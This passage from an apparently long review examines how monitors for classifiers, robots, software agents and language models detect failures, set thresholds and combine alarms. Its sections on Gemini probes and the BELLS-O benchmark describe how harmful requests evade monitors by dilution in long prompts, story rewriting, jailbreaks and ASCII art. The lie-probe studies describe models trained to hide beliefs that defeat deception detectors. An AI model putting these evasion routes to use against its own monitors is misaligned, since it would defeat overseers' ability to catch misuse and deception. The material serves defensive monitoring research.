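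Of the 385 test cases, 375 come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 artificial corruptions at five strengths. The other ten use natural photographs that are hard to classify and artistic renditions such as drawings. The tests include noise, blur and weather, but no new classes, deliberate attacks, black frames or missed objects.

The improvements were also small. CANARY raised the average AUROC from 0.8537 to 0.8545 for one vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 for the network with the weakest softmax score. It gave softmax a weight of 0.95 for two of the five networks and between 0.70 and 0.80 for the other three, so it relies mainly on softmax and shares many of its failures. For one network tested on the hard natural photographs, softmax had an AUROC of 0.554 and CANARY 0.556, both close to guessing. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method can't detect an error when the image looks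 typical of the wrong class in every respect.

Deliberate attacks could be a serious gap in monitoring, and a monitor that relies mainly on softmax confidence would probably detect them poorly. Kalita and Singh attacked classifiers by changing each pixel by at most 2 of its 255 brightness steps. Softmax confidence separated clean images from attacked ones with an AUROC of only 0.37, because it tended to be higher on the attacked images. Checking whether the classifier's answer stayed the same under small changes gave 0.83, although this check was worse than softmax at finding errors on clean images. An attacker who knew about the check could evade it, but then fewer attacks fooled the classifier.

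### When a warning sign changes its meaning

A signal can also be misleading in a new setting. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) studied networks that detect diseases in chest X-rays. They measured how strongly each saliency map, which shows the parts of the image that influenced the answer, concentrated on the chest. They expected wrong answers to depend more on irrelevant areas.

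At the hospital that supplied the training data, a convolutional network's maps were slightly more concentrated on the chest for wrong findings than for correct ones, after allowing for the network's confidence. An error detector fitted there therefore treated concentration as evidence of error. On X-rays from two hospitals in Hanoi, concentration instead suggested a correct finding, and including it lowered the detector's AUROC by 0.023.

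Much of the reversal came from a change in the mix of cases. For the convolutional network, the concentration score alone had an AUROC of 0.484 at the first hospital and 0.618 in Hanoi. Within individual findings, such as an enlarged heart, the typical values were 0.51 and 0.53, so the score barely predicted errors at either hospital. The overall AUROC rose because the network reported a different set of findings in Hanoi and was wrong about them at different rates.

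Which robot monitor performs better can also depend on the tasks. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) compares a learned failure predictor with a simple novelty score. The learned predictor did better by 0.073 on one suite of simulated tasks and worse by 0.057 on another.

### Short and long prompts to a language model

Companies also use monitors to detect harmful requests to language models. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations, so it needs much less computation than asking another language model to review every request. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to recognise when users ask Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of the probes only on short prompts.

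The simplest probe gives each token, a word or piece of a word, a score and takes the average. If $x_j$ is the list of activations for token $j$ and $v$ is a list of learned weights, the score for a prompt of $n$ tokens is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v^{\top} x_j$$

This probe missed 13.7% of short attacks but 99.1% of attacks hidden in very long prompts full of computer code. It averages scores over all tokens, so a short harmful passage has little effect on the result in a long prompt. Suppose 50 harmful tokens score 2 each and all others score −1. The average is 0.5 in a prompt of 100 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. An attention probe, which gives more weight to tokens that look important, still missed 87.9% of the long attacks.

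The table compares five monitors. "Story attacks" are cyberattack requests that another model rewrote as part of a narrative.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Story attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 70.5% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% | 43.4% | 0.0% |
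| Probe using the highest token scores | 9.5% | 0.0% | 7.6% | 38.5% | 82.1% |
| Probe using short windows of tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 2.4% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a judge | 8.6% | 6.1% | 8.7% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

Using the highest token scores prevents dilution, but a longer prompt contains more harmless tokens that could score highly by chance. If one harmless token in 500,000 crossed the threshold, a prompt of 100 tokens would almost never cause a false alarm, while one of 900,000 would cause one about 83% of the time. The window probe averages scores over ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single stray token is less likely to trigger it.

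The window probe largely solved the problem of long prompts without being trained on them, but it missed 42.5% of story attacks. It missed only 2.4% of known jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safety training. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed more of the jailbreaks but about half as many of the story attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that no method is best across all these changes.

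Part of the drop on long prompts may come from the threshold. The average and attention probes flagged almost no harmless long prompts, so a lower threshold for long inputs might have caught more attacks.

### Disguised requests

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 monitors for language models, including small dedicated classifiers and general models instructed to judge each request. Two of the general models did almost equally well on plainly worded harmful requests, with Ministral 3B detecting 92.9% and gpt-oss-120b detecting 93.5%. On jailbreaks, Ministral 3B detected 74.4% and gpt-oss-120b detected 88.2%, a gap that the results on plain requests gave no reason to expect.

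Detection rates also varied between disguises. When attackers wrote harmful requests as ASCII art, which forms letters from keyboard characters, the median detection rate was 11.6%. Seventeen of the 19 monitors caught fewer than half of these requests, and the two that did better also flagged most harmless ASCII art.

Dedicated classifiers matched the best general models on plain requests but raised far more false alarms on harmless requests in jailbreak form. Two of them did best on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. One caught 92.1% of injections with few false alarms, while no general model caught more than 69.2%. This comparison is unfair to the general models, because they were told to look for harm, not injected commands. The study tested nearly all the dedicated classifiers only on the task they were built for, so it can't show how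 well most of them would transfer to other tasks.

*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, gives more direct evidence that success on one kind of failure doesn't guarantee success on another. It reports that dedicated systems recognised some known jailbreak patterns but sometimes detected almost none of the harmful questions that users asked directly, even though the jailbreaks look harder to detect.

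### Prompted lies and trained lies

Researchers have also built probes to detect when a language model lies, and they usually test these probes by telling a model to lie about a fact it knows. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) checked whether such detectors also work on models that have learned to lie through training. They trained 13 models to act on a hidden belief and deny it. One model, for example, behaved as if the user were female but said it had no information about the user's gender. Its written reasoning showed that it held the belief.

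The measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers accepted, so guessing gives 0.5. The median for detectors that read activations or word probabilities was between 0.81 and 0.85 on prompted lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 on trained lies. A language model that read the written reasoning still scored 0.82 on trained lies, but it had an advantage because the researchers had kept only models whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief.

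A monitor can transfer very well across some changes and badly across others. *Rift* (2026) reports that a lie probe trained on one family of language models reached an average AUROC of 0.933 on another. The probe also worked when the lie was prompted in a different way, and a probe trained on English lies separated lies from honest answers perfectly in four other languages. These tests changed the model, the language and the format, but they don't show that the probe can detect lies instilled by training.

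*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) found large differences even without special training. A standard probe had an AUC of 0.984 in a game where the model was told to lie, and 0.374 on a test where pressure led the model to contradict facts it knew. Separate probes, each trained on part of one dataset, had AUCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations did contain the information. But a probe fitted to one kind of deception used patterns that didn't identify the others.

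Better training may help probes carry over to other kinds of failure. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) asked a model to play contrasting characters, such as deceptive and honest ones, and found the main directions in which its activations changed. Probes that used only these directions transferred better across ten datasets than probes that used the raw activations. This suggests that ordinary probes also learn irrelevant features of their training examples.

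### Why a single-scenario test flatters a monitor

Researchers usually choose a method because it does well on the scenario they are studying, and Natarajan and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. Their standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689 over the ten datasets. The average was 0.721 when they had to choose one probe in advance for all ten, and 0.797 when they picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing the results. A paper about one kind of deception reports something like 0.797, but a company that deploys one probe against unknown kinds should expect something closer to 0.721.

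A test may also be too easy because its two groups of inputs differ in obvious ways. A monitor can separate animal photographs from house numbers without any information about the network's mistakes. Similarly, if every jailbreak in a test is harmful and every harmless request is undisguised, a monitor can succeed by detecting the disguise. Waibl and colleagues included harmless requests in the same disguises. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, flagged 95.3% of the harmful requests and 81.9% of the harmless ones.

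Test data can also contain accidental clues. Waibl and colleagues used a Mistral model to write some of their harmful requests, and in an early run a monitor from the same company scored about 97%. After another model paraphrased those requests, the score fell to 94%, while the other monitors' scores barely changed. The monitor had probably been recognising a related model's writing style.

Tests for unfamiliar inputs usually leave out the errors most common in ordinary use. Jaeger and colleagues point out that the standard test gives a monitor credit for accepting any familiar image, even one the network misclassified.

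Averages can hide the worst case, even in a broad test. Kramár and colleagues combined their results into one weighted error rate, in which a false alarm on ordinary requests counted ten times as much as a missed attack. This weighting makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, but it gave the probe that missed 99.1% of long attacks an error rate of only 6.2%.

### What happens in a mixture

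Suppose a camera system makes 200 errors on 10,000 images (these numbers are invented). Its monitor is excellent at detecting novel inputs but much weaker at detecting other kinds of failure.

| Cause | Images | Errors | Share of errors | Monitor's recall | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 20 | 20 | 10% | 0.95 | 19 |
| Bad weather | 250 | 50 | 25% | 0.50 | 25 |
| Ordinary images | 9,720 | 120 | 60% | 0.20 | 24 |
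| Other causes | 10 | 10 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 100% | 0.34 | 68 |

If $\pi_k$ is the share of errors that come from cause $k$ and $r_k$ is the monitor's recall on those errors, the overall recall is

$$R = \sum_k \pi_k r_k = 0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.25 \times 0.50 + 0.60 \times 0.20 + 0.05 \times 0 = 0.34$$

A paper that tested the monitor only on novelties would report a recall of 0.95. But in use, the monitor would miss 132 of the 200 errors, so the safety gain would be 0.0068 and the residual hazard 0.0132.

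Perfect recall on novelties, where the monitor already does best, would catch only one more error, while raising recall on ordinary errors from 0.20 to 0.40 would catch 24 more. Another monitor with a recall of only 0.60 on novelties, 0.40 on ordinary errors and the same results elsewhere would catch 85 of the 200 errors, despite scoring much worse on the novelty test.

The original monitor's overall recall depends on the mix of errors where the system operates. If novelties caused 60% of the errors and ordinary images 10%, its overall recall would be 0.715. Without knowing the mix, an engineer could say only that it was between 0 and 0.95.

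The shares in the formula are shares of errors, not of images. Bad weather affects 2.5% of the images in the example but causes 25% of the errors. An engineer needs to know how often each condition occurs and how often the network fails in it. The recall figures must also all use the same threshold, since a deployed monitor can't switch to the best threshold for each cause unless it can recognise the cause. The formula assumes each error has one cause, so an unknown object in fog would need its own row.

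### What narrow tests are good for

A narrow test can show why a monitor fails. Kramár and colleagues kept the kind of attack the same and changed the length of the prompt, which exposed the weakness of averaging over tokens. They could then design probes for that problem, and the share of long attacks missed fell from 87.9% with the attention probe to 3.0% with the window probe. If they had tested only on a large mixed test set, the same failure might have looked like a slightly worse average with no obvious cause.

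This is also a reason to leave some errors out of a test. When Jaeger and colleagues test monitors on new classes, they remove the network's errors on familiar images because they would obscure how well a monitor detects the new classes. They report results on ordinary errors separately, so the omission doesn't hide a weakness.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend narrow monitors as well as narrow tests, arguing that an organisation should decide which kinds of deception worry it most and choose probes to match. In their experiments with artificial data, matched probes often beat the standard probe when the kind of deception was known in advance. This approach suits an organisation with a specific concern, but it doesn't protect against a kind of deception that nobody has thought of.

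Broad benchmarks can't replace separate results for each kind of failure, because their total scores depend on the mix of failures chosen. Shin and Kim's count of 385 cases gives artificial corruptions 97% of the weight, and a real camera is unlikely to encounter failures in those proportions. An engineer with separate results can weight each one by how often that kind of failure occurs in their own system, and recalculate when the system moves to a new city or hospital.

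## What wide coverage costs in false alarms

Even an engineer who knows which failures to expect has to set a monitor's threshold before they happen. A stricter threshold catches more failures but also rejects more correct outputs. Adding monitors for other kinds of failure also catches more, but each new monitor adds its own false alarms.

### Setting a threshold in advance

Dang and colleagues tested how much choosing a good threshold depends on seeing the right failures beforehand. They built 24 monitors by attaching four kinds of monitor to each of six image classifiers, and tested each against nine threats of the same kinds Guérin and colleagues had used: three novelties, three covariate shifts and three attacks. Each test mixed familiar images with a single threat, and a rejection counted as correct only if the classifier had got the image wrong.

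They tuned the thresholds on four different collections of images. The smallest held only familiar images, including some that the classifier got wrong. The other three added examples of the threat being tested, of the eight remaining threats, or of all nine.

They also compared two ways of picking the best threshold on each collection. One was the F1 score, which had often led to thresholds that rejected everything. To make this less likely, they repeated examples from the smaller group until errors and correct answers were roughly balanced. The other was the g-mean,

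$$g = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})}$$

which is zero for a monitor that rejects everything. F1 generally gave higher recall, and the g-mean gave fewer false alarms.

Thresholds worked best when they were tuned on familiar images plus the threat used in the test. They were worse without that threat, even when the other eight were included. Adding the tested threat to those eight made no significant difference, which Dang and colleagues think was because the other threats diluted it.

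The table shows one case, a Mahalanobis monitor on CIFAR-10 tested against the fast gradient sign attack. Dang and colleagues chose it because its results varied unusually widely.

| Images used for tuning | Measure | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | F1 | 0.971 | 0.451 |
| Familiar and this attack | F1 | 0.909 | 0.319 |
| Familiar and the other threats | F1 | 0.937 | 0.351 |
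| Familiar only | g-mean | 0.909 | 0.319 |
| Familiar and this attack | g-mean | 0.879 | 0.287 |
| Familiar and the other threats | g-mean | 0.613 | 0.157 |

The AUROC is 0.848 in every row because only the threshold changes. In 1,000 images with 250 errors, the threshold in the first row would catch about 243 errors and raise 338 false alarms, while the one in the last row would catch 153 and raise 118.

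The other threats moved the threshold in opposite directions. Tuning for the g-mean loosened it to avoid rejecting strange-looking images that the classifier got right, and tuning for F1 tightened it to catch barely visible changes that caused errors.

Dang and colleagues advise engineers to tune the monitor on familiar images plus the expected threat if a safety analysis has identified one. Otherwise, they recommend tuning it on familiar images alone, using the g-mean. This gave a better balance than the common rule of accepting 95% of correct predictions, which raised fewer false alarms but missed more errors.

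They tested one threat at a time because a network is unlikely to encounter several at once. Over a month of driving, though, a car may encounter many of them in turn, and a single threshold has to work for them all. Their results don't show how well any of these thresholds would work on such a mixture.

### Tuning to a stated objective

Monitizer, a software library by Azeem and colleagues, makes the trade-off explicit. The user states an objective, such as detecting as many blurred images as possible while still accepting at least 70% of normal ones. The software then tests many settings for the monitor on a validation set and keeps the best. It can pick settings at random, search a grid or follow the gradient of the objective. If the user wants to detect several kinds of failure, the software repeats the search with different weights on each kind, so the user can see how much detection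 of one kind must fall to improve detection of another.

The 70% in the example is a lenient limit. A monitor that only just met it would raise three false alarms a second on a camera that takes ten normal frames a second. The limit also affects which monitor looks best. Azeem and colleagues tuned four monitors on handwritten digits to detect CIFAR-10 photographs, requiring each monitor to accept at least 70% of the digits. The monitor that models activations with Gaussian distributions detected the most photographs but accepted only about 70% of the digits. The other three accepted more digits and detected fewer photographs, so part of the Gaussian monitor's lead came from its higher false-alarm rate.

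Some monitors detect one kind of failure well but cannot catch another at any threshold without rejecting nearly all normal inputs. On another digit network, a monitor called GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.89 for noisy images, the best of the 19 monitors compared, but 0.00 for images with inverted colours. It scored almost every inverted image as less suspect than almost every normal one, so a threshold strict enough to reject the inverted images would reject nearly all the normal ones too.

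Monitizer also needs examples of the failures named in the objective. Its results on those failures correspond to the most favourable condition in Dang and colleagues' study, where the tuning set contained the right threat.

### Conformal calibration

A builder who has no examples of failure can use a tolerable false-alarm rate to set the monitor's threshold. Conformal calibration does this with the same idea as the prediction allowances described earlier.

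Suppose a monitor gives each robot run a suspicion score, where a higher score means the run is more likely to fail. Nine successful runs score 0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.30, 0.33, 0.41, 0.47 and 0.58, and the builder sets the threshold at the highest, 0.58. If a tenth successful run happens under the same conditions, each of the ten runs is equally likely to have the highest score, so the new run has a one in ten chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm.

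In general, with $n$ successful runs and a target rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score in position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

counting up from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With nine runs and a target of 10%, this gives position nine. With eight runs it also gives position nine, which doesn't exist, so eight are too few.

The 10% is an average over the sets of nine runs the builder might have collected. An unlucky set can have a low maximum and cause many more false alarms. With nine runs, the chance of a false-alarm rate above 20% is $0.8^9$, or about 13%. With 99 runs, that chance is below 1%.

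The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that the old and new runs could have come in any order. Suppose the workshop lights dim and every successful run now scores 0.2 higher. A run then sets off an alarm if it would have scored above 0.38 before, as three of the original nine did. The false-alarm rate would rise from 10% to roughly a third, even though the robot works as well as before.

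Builders often calibrate monitors under one set of conditions and deploy them under another. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) sets the threshold for a robot failure monitor using successful runs of known tasks, then applies it to new tasks. The paper acknowledges that exchangeability holds only approximately in this setting and describes the approach as standard practice.

*ConfGuard* (2026) presents a monitor for software agents that schedule machine maintenance. When the calibration and deployment machines came from the same source, the monitor raised false alarms on an average of 2.1% to 3.4% of a healthy machine's readings, within the 5% limit. According to the paper, the calibration machines must represent the conditions the monitor will meet. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes a monitor that looks for changes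 in the scores of a program that screens requests to a language model. The monitor's false-alarm rate rose 5.4-fold on varied production traffic when Leong did not recalibrate it on representative traffic.

Even when exchangeability holds, the guarantee covers only false alarms, not how many failures the monitor will catch.

### Thresholds that keep adapting

If conditions keep changing, the threshold can change with them. *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, from November 2026, describes a robot monitor that keeps learning after release. After each run, it finds out whether the robot succeeded and refits the last layer of its failure predictor. If the run was a success, it also adjusts its threshold $\tau$:

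$$\tau \leftarrow \tau + \eta\left(e - \alpha\right)$$

Here $e$ is 1 if the monitor raised a false alarm on that run and 0 if it didn't. The target $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the step $\eta$ is 0.05. As with the adaptive allowances described earlier, the adjustments cancel out when the monitor raises false alarms at the target rate, which is one in ten successful runs.

Only successful runs change the threshold, because an alarm on a failed run isn't false. When the researchers updated it after every run instead, the updates pushed the alarm rate towards 10% of all runs, although far more than 10% were failing. The monitor then flagged only 29% of failures, compared with 94% under the success-only rule.

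Across six sets of simulated tasks, the streaming monitor's false-alarm rate was between 0.082 and 0.089, while that of an existing monitor with a fixed conformal threshold ranged from 0.082 to 0.232. The simulated changes included dimmer light, recoloured objects, a moved camera and worn parts. Even in the first 20 runs after a change, the streaming monitor's rate was only 0.10 to 0.12.

The exception was compound drift, when the light and the objects changed together and the false-alarm rate rose to between 0.19 and 0.37. A version that adapted its threshold but not its failure predictor had a rate of 0.14 to 0.28.

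The threshold corrects itself slowly under compound drift because it is adjusted using successful runs, and there are few of them. After $N$ successful runs, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed to be within $21/N$ of the target, which is about 0.02 after 1,000 successes. But in one set of tasks, 78% of runs failed under compound drift. A block of 60 runs would contain about 13 successes, and $21/13$ is more than 1, so the guarantee allows any false-alarm rate. The guarantee also applies only to the total over all conditions, so the rate can be far above the target for a week even when the overall average is close to it.

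This approach also depends on someone reporting how each run ended. In the tests, alarms never stopped the robot, so every successful run could be used to update the threshold. In deployment, stopping a run after an alarm would hide whether the alarm was false. The evidence on false alarms comes only from simulation, because the recorded runs of real robots included too few calibration runs to set a 10% threshold.

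An adaptive threshold can also adjust to a real fault. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) analysed a monitor that applies the same update at every step, with no information about what went wrong. If a fault raises the score by $c$ per step, the alarm rate settles at $\alpha + c/\eta$. With the settings above, a fault that adds 0.0005 per step raises the alarm rate from 10% to 11%. After 1,000 steps the score has climbed by 0.5, and the alarm rate is still 11%. A sudden jump of 0.5 would cause about ten extra alarms in total before the rate returned to 10%.

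Atarmla proves that any monitor required to tolerate harmless drift has a similar weakness. Suppose harmless drift can move the score by up to $v$ per step in either direction. If drift lowers the score by $v$ per step while a fault raises it by $2v$, the score rises by $v$ per step, which harmless drift alone could also cause. A monitor that seldom raises alarms for harmless drift will therefore seldom raise one for this fault, however long it waits.

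### Joining alarms with OR and AND

Since no single score covers every failure, engineers can run several monitors and combine their results. The OR rule rejects an output if any monitor does, and the AND rule rejects it only if they all do. Suppose one monitor has a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, and another has 0.50 and 0.05. The table shows the pair's recall and false-alarm rate under each rule if the two monitors are independent, and the full range of possible values if they aren't.

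| Rule | Recall if independent | Possible recall | False-alarm rate if independent | Possible false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.80 | 0.60–1.00 | 0.145 | 0.10–0.15 |
| AND | 0.30 | 0.10–0.50 | 0.005 | 0–0.05 |

For $k$ independent monitors with false-alarm rates $\varphi_1, \dots, \varphi_k$, the OR rule gives

$$\varphi_{\text{OR}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1-\varphi_i)$$

and the AND rule gives the product of the rates. The same formulas apply to recall. Without independence, the joint rate under OR lies between the largest single rate and the sum of them all, or 1 if the sum is larger.

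OR is most useful when the monitors miss different errors, and AND when they raise different false alarms. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) makes this point with two monitors for a language model, one that reads patterns in the model's activations and a hand-written sentence parser. The activation monitor's false-alarm rate roughly doubled under each change in the data, while the parser raised no false alarms. Joined by AND, they caught every case without a false alarm. But a pair joined by AND misses anything that either monitor misses, so the parser must also have caught every case on its own, and the test shows no benefit from adding the activation monitor.

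Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) report a more informative test on robots in *ReAP*. One monitor judges the current camera image, and the other predicts where the robot's next actions will lead. They calibrate each monitor's threshold separately and raise an alarm if either threshold is crossed. One of their measures is balanced accuracy, which here is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successful runs without a false alarm. On the OpenVLA robot network, the better monitor alone scored 0.764 and the pair scored 0.770. On another network, $\pi_0$, combining the monitors raised the score from 0.838 to 0.865.

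Balanced accuracy gives failures and successes equal weight, so a small gain can turn into a loss where failures are rare. For OpenVLA, the gain of 0.006 means recall rose by only 0.012 more than the false-alarm rate. If the false-alarm rate rose by 0.05 and 100 of 1,000 runs failed, the pair would catch about six more failures than the better monitor alone but raise 45 more false alarms.

Engineers can limit the joint false-alarm rate of an OR rule by making each monitor less sensitive. Leong describes two standard corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the joint target rate $\alpha$ by the number of monitors $k$, and it works whether or not the monitors are independent. The Šidák correction sets each monitor's rate to $1-(1-\alpha)^{1/k}$, which is slightly higher but assumes independence. For three monitors and a joint target of 5%, the Bonferroni rate is about 1.67% per monitor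 and the Šidák rate is about 1.70%.

Either correction lowers each monitor's recall on the errors it was built to catch, and the loss grows as monitors are added. Suppose a monitor's scores follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong outputs, with centres two standard deviations apart. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the monitor catches 64% of the errors. If Bonferroni's correction splits that 5% among three monitors, it catches 45%, and if among ten, 28%.

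Majority voting can reduce false alarms without lowering recall, but only if the monitors can all detect the same errors. For example, if three independent monitors each have a recall of 0.60 and a false-alarm rate of 0.10, requiring two votes raises the recall to 0.65 and cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.028. If each monitor specialises in a different kind of failure, a failure that only one of them can detect will rarely get two votes.

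### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues used the OR rule to combine three monitors on their runway detector. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle are inside the operational design domain (ODD), another checks the four simple image properties, and the box monitor checks the network's activations. The table gives the safety gain (errors rejected), residual hazard (errors accepted) and availability cost (correct outputs rejected), each as a share of all 2,212 ordinary test images. The last column follows from the others.

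| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| ODD and box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 17.6% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together the three monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half. Their joint gain of 0.097 was only about three quarters of the sum of their separate gains, 0.127, although Dario and colleagues say the two nearly match. The losses in availability overlapped by a similar amount, with a sum of 0.375 and a joint loss of 0.311. Independent monitors would have had a joint gain of about 0.102 and a joint loss of 0.322, so these three overlapped slightly more.

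The larger problem is that the monitors picked out errors only slightly better than random selection would have. The three monitors rejected 41% of the images, and only 24% of those were errors. Rejecting the same number at random would have given a safety gain of 0.082. The residual hazard halved, but the system also accepted far fewer outputs, so the error rate among accepted outputs fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%.

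Adding the image-property check to the other two monitors barely changed that rate. About 18% of the extra images it rejected were errors, the same as the error rate among all the images the other two had accepted, so on this test set it did no better than rejecting images at random.

The lost availability includes rejected correct outputs on images outside the ODD, where engineers never meant to use the detector. On the images that the ODD monitor accepted, the other two monitors caught about a third of the errors and rejected about 24% of the correct outputs.

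The image-property check appears much stronger on corrupted images. With mild Gaussian noise, it had a safety gain of 0.319 and left no residual hazard, but it had an availability cost of 0.679 and rejected 99.8% of the images. A monitor that rejected every image would have been just as safe, and the box monitor could add almost nothing to the check.

Three monitors still don't guarantee wide coverage. With medium frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 39% of the images. The image-property and box monitors together caught only 29% of those errors and rejected 35% of the correct outputs. The ODD monitor couldn't help because the blur didn't affect the aircraft's position or angle.

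### Two monitors for a software agent

Combining rule-based monitors can add far fewer false alarms. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) tests two of them on an agent that responds to computer incidents by repairing systems and sending reports. One checks the order of events. It allows a repair only after a recent approval and a recent backup, and blocks any report that another program has marked as secret. The other inspects the report itself, checking the text for a secret key and the destination against an approved list.

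Ferrando combined an order monitor and a report monitor using a common form of OR, in which any rejection blocks the request. The test contained 34 requests, six of them unsafe. The order monitor alone missed a report to an unapproved address and a secret report with the wrong label. The report monitor alone missed two repairs without valid approval. Together they blocked all six unsafe requests and none of the 28 safe ones.

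Each monitor applied an exact rule to information that showed directly whether a request broke that rule, so it did not need a threshold for uncertain scores. The monitors made mistakes when information was missing. In another test, an agent needed approval for each incident before reporting on it, and the two monitors together correctly judged six unsafe and two safe reports. Ferrando then hid the events that recorded approvals, and the order monitor blocked both safe reports. When the events no longer showed which incident an approval belonged to, one unsafe report got through.

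A monitor's memory can also cause false alarms. A monitor that treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation will keep rejecting safe requests. Ferrando's order monitor checks only whether the current request is allowed, so the agent could still send a public report after the monitor had blocked a secret one.

Going from no monitors to eight added less than a millisecond per request, but these were dummy monitors that answered immediately. Ferrando wrote the action sequences by hand and doesn't claim to estimate how often the method would work on real tasks.

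### Whether the cost is worth paying

The best argument for layering monitors is that they catch different errors. No single runway monitor had a safety gain above 0.046, but the three together reached 0.097. Each of Ferrando's two monitors caught every error the other missed. Dario and colleagues also consider it acceptable to reject many foggy or noisy images because such images are rare.

That defence doesn't apply to false alarms on ordinary images. If 1% of the images have mild noise and the system rejects all of them, they add less than 0.01 to the overall availability cost. The three monitors still reject correct outputs on 31% of the ordinary test images. Dario and colleagues themselves conclude that availability is too low for use in safety-critical systems.

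A simple cost model shows how serious this is. Suppose that accepting a wrong output costs $k$ times as much as rejecting a right one. The average cost per image is then

$$k \times RH + AC$$

With the runway figures, using no monitor is best when $k$ is below about 1.7. The box monitor alone is best from there to about 3.9, and the box and ODD monitors together are best from 3.9 to 4.7. Above 4.7, the best option is to reject everything, which means not using the detector. Using all three monitors together is never clearly best.

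A crash on landing would be far worse than 4.7 unnecessary rejections, which suggests that nobody should rely on this detector with these monitors. But the model gives all errors the same weight, and many of the errors in this test may have been boxes that were only slightly out of place. It also treats each image separately, while a real landing system receives a stream of them. If rejections were independent, the chance of rejecting ten images in a row would be about one in 8,000, and the system could wait for the next accepted image. However, if the monitors reject images because an airport looks unlike those in the training data, they may reject every image during the approach.

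A more accurate network alone wouldn't solve the problem. If the detector were wrong on only 2% of images and the three monitors kept the same recall and false-alarm rate, they would reject about 40 correct outputs for every error they caught, up from about three now. *RESCUE* (2026) reports that robot monitors with good detection scores can also do more harm than good once false alarms and interventions are taken into account.

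The agent example suggests when another monitor is worth adding. If a missed error does $k$ times as much harm as a false alarm, an extra monitor reduces total harm when errors make up more than $1/(1+k)$ of the additional outputs it rejects. For $k = 20$, that threshold is about 5%. Engineers should measure this share on the outputs that the existing monitors accept, because rejecting an output twice adds no safety.

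## Whether an alarm comes in time to prevent harm

In the cost model for the runway detector, a wrong output does no harm once it is rejected. That assumption is reasonable for separate images. In a moving machine, however, each output affects what happens next, so a correct alarm can come too late, and the response to it can also cause harm.

### What separate images leave out

In a test on separate images, a wrong answer has no effect on the next image, but when a robot grasps a cup badly, the next image shows a badly held cup, and the robot has to continue from there. If each step of a 220-step task had a 0.1% chance of an error that the robot couldn't correct, about 20% of runs would fail. The real rate may be higher, because an early error can put the robot in positions that its training covered poorly.

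Vision-language-action (VLA) models such as OpenVLA turn images and an instruction into robot movements. Many of them issue a batch of actions, and the robot carries out the whole batch before the model uses a new image. *CheckVLA* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a batch of 50 actions carried out at ten per second. An object slips in the gripper at step 15, but the model gets no new image until step 50, so for 3.5 seconds the arm continues with movements planned for a firm grip. The model's confidence when it issued the batch can't reveal the slip, because the slip hadn't happened yet.

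Some failures also become unavoidable before they are visible. *PREFAIL* studies a robot arm that carries a box on a flat plate at full speed, with only friction holding the box in place. To find the last moment at which an emergency stop would save the box, the researchers replay a failed run, in simulation and on a physical robot, and stop the arm at different steps. They use binary search to choose the steps, until a stop at one step saves the box and a stop at the next doesn't.

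An alarm can also come too early to be useful. In the same study, nine versions of an existing monitor flagged every simulated run, on average after 8% to 27% of the movement. Stopping at those alarms would have prevented the drops, but the robot would never have delivered a box.

### Detection time and the recoverability horizon

Let $s_t$ be the run's suspicion score at step $t$ and $\tau$ the threshold. The detection time is the step at which the monitor first raises an alarm:

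$$T = \min\{t : s_t > \tau\}$$

If the score never crosses the threshold, $T$ is infinite. Researchers often divide $T$ by the length of the run, so 0.6 means the alarm came 60% of the way through.

The recoverability horizon, a term from *RESCUE* (October 2026), is the last step at which some available response still has a good enough chance of saving the task. If $Q(x_t, a)$ is the chance that the robot completes the task in the remaining time when it makes response $a$ in state $x_t$, and $q$ is the chance required, then

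$$H = \max\{t : \max_a Q(x_t, a) \geq q\}$$

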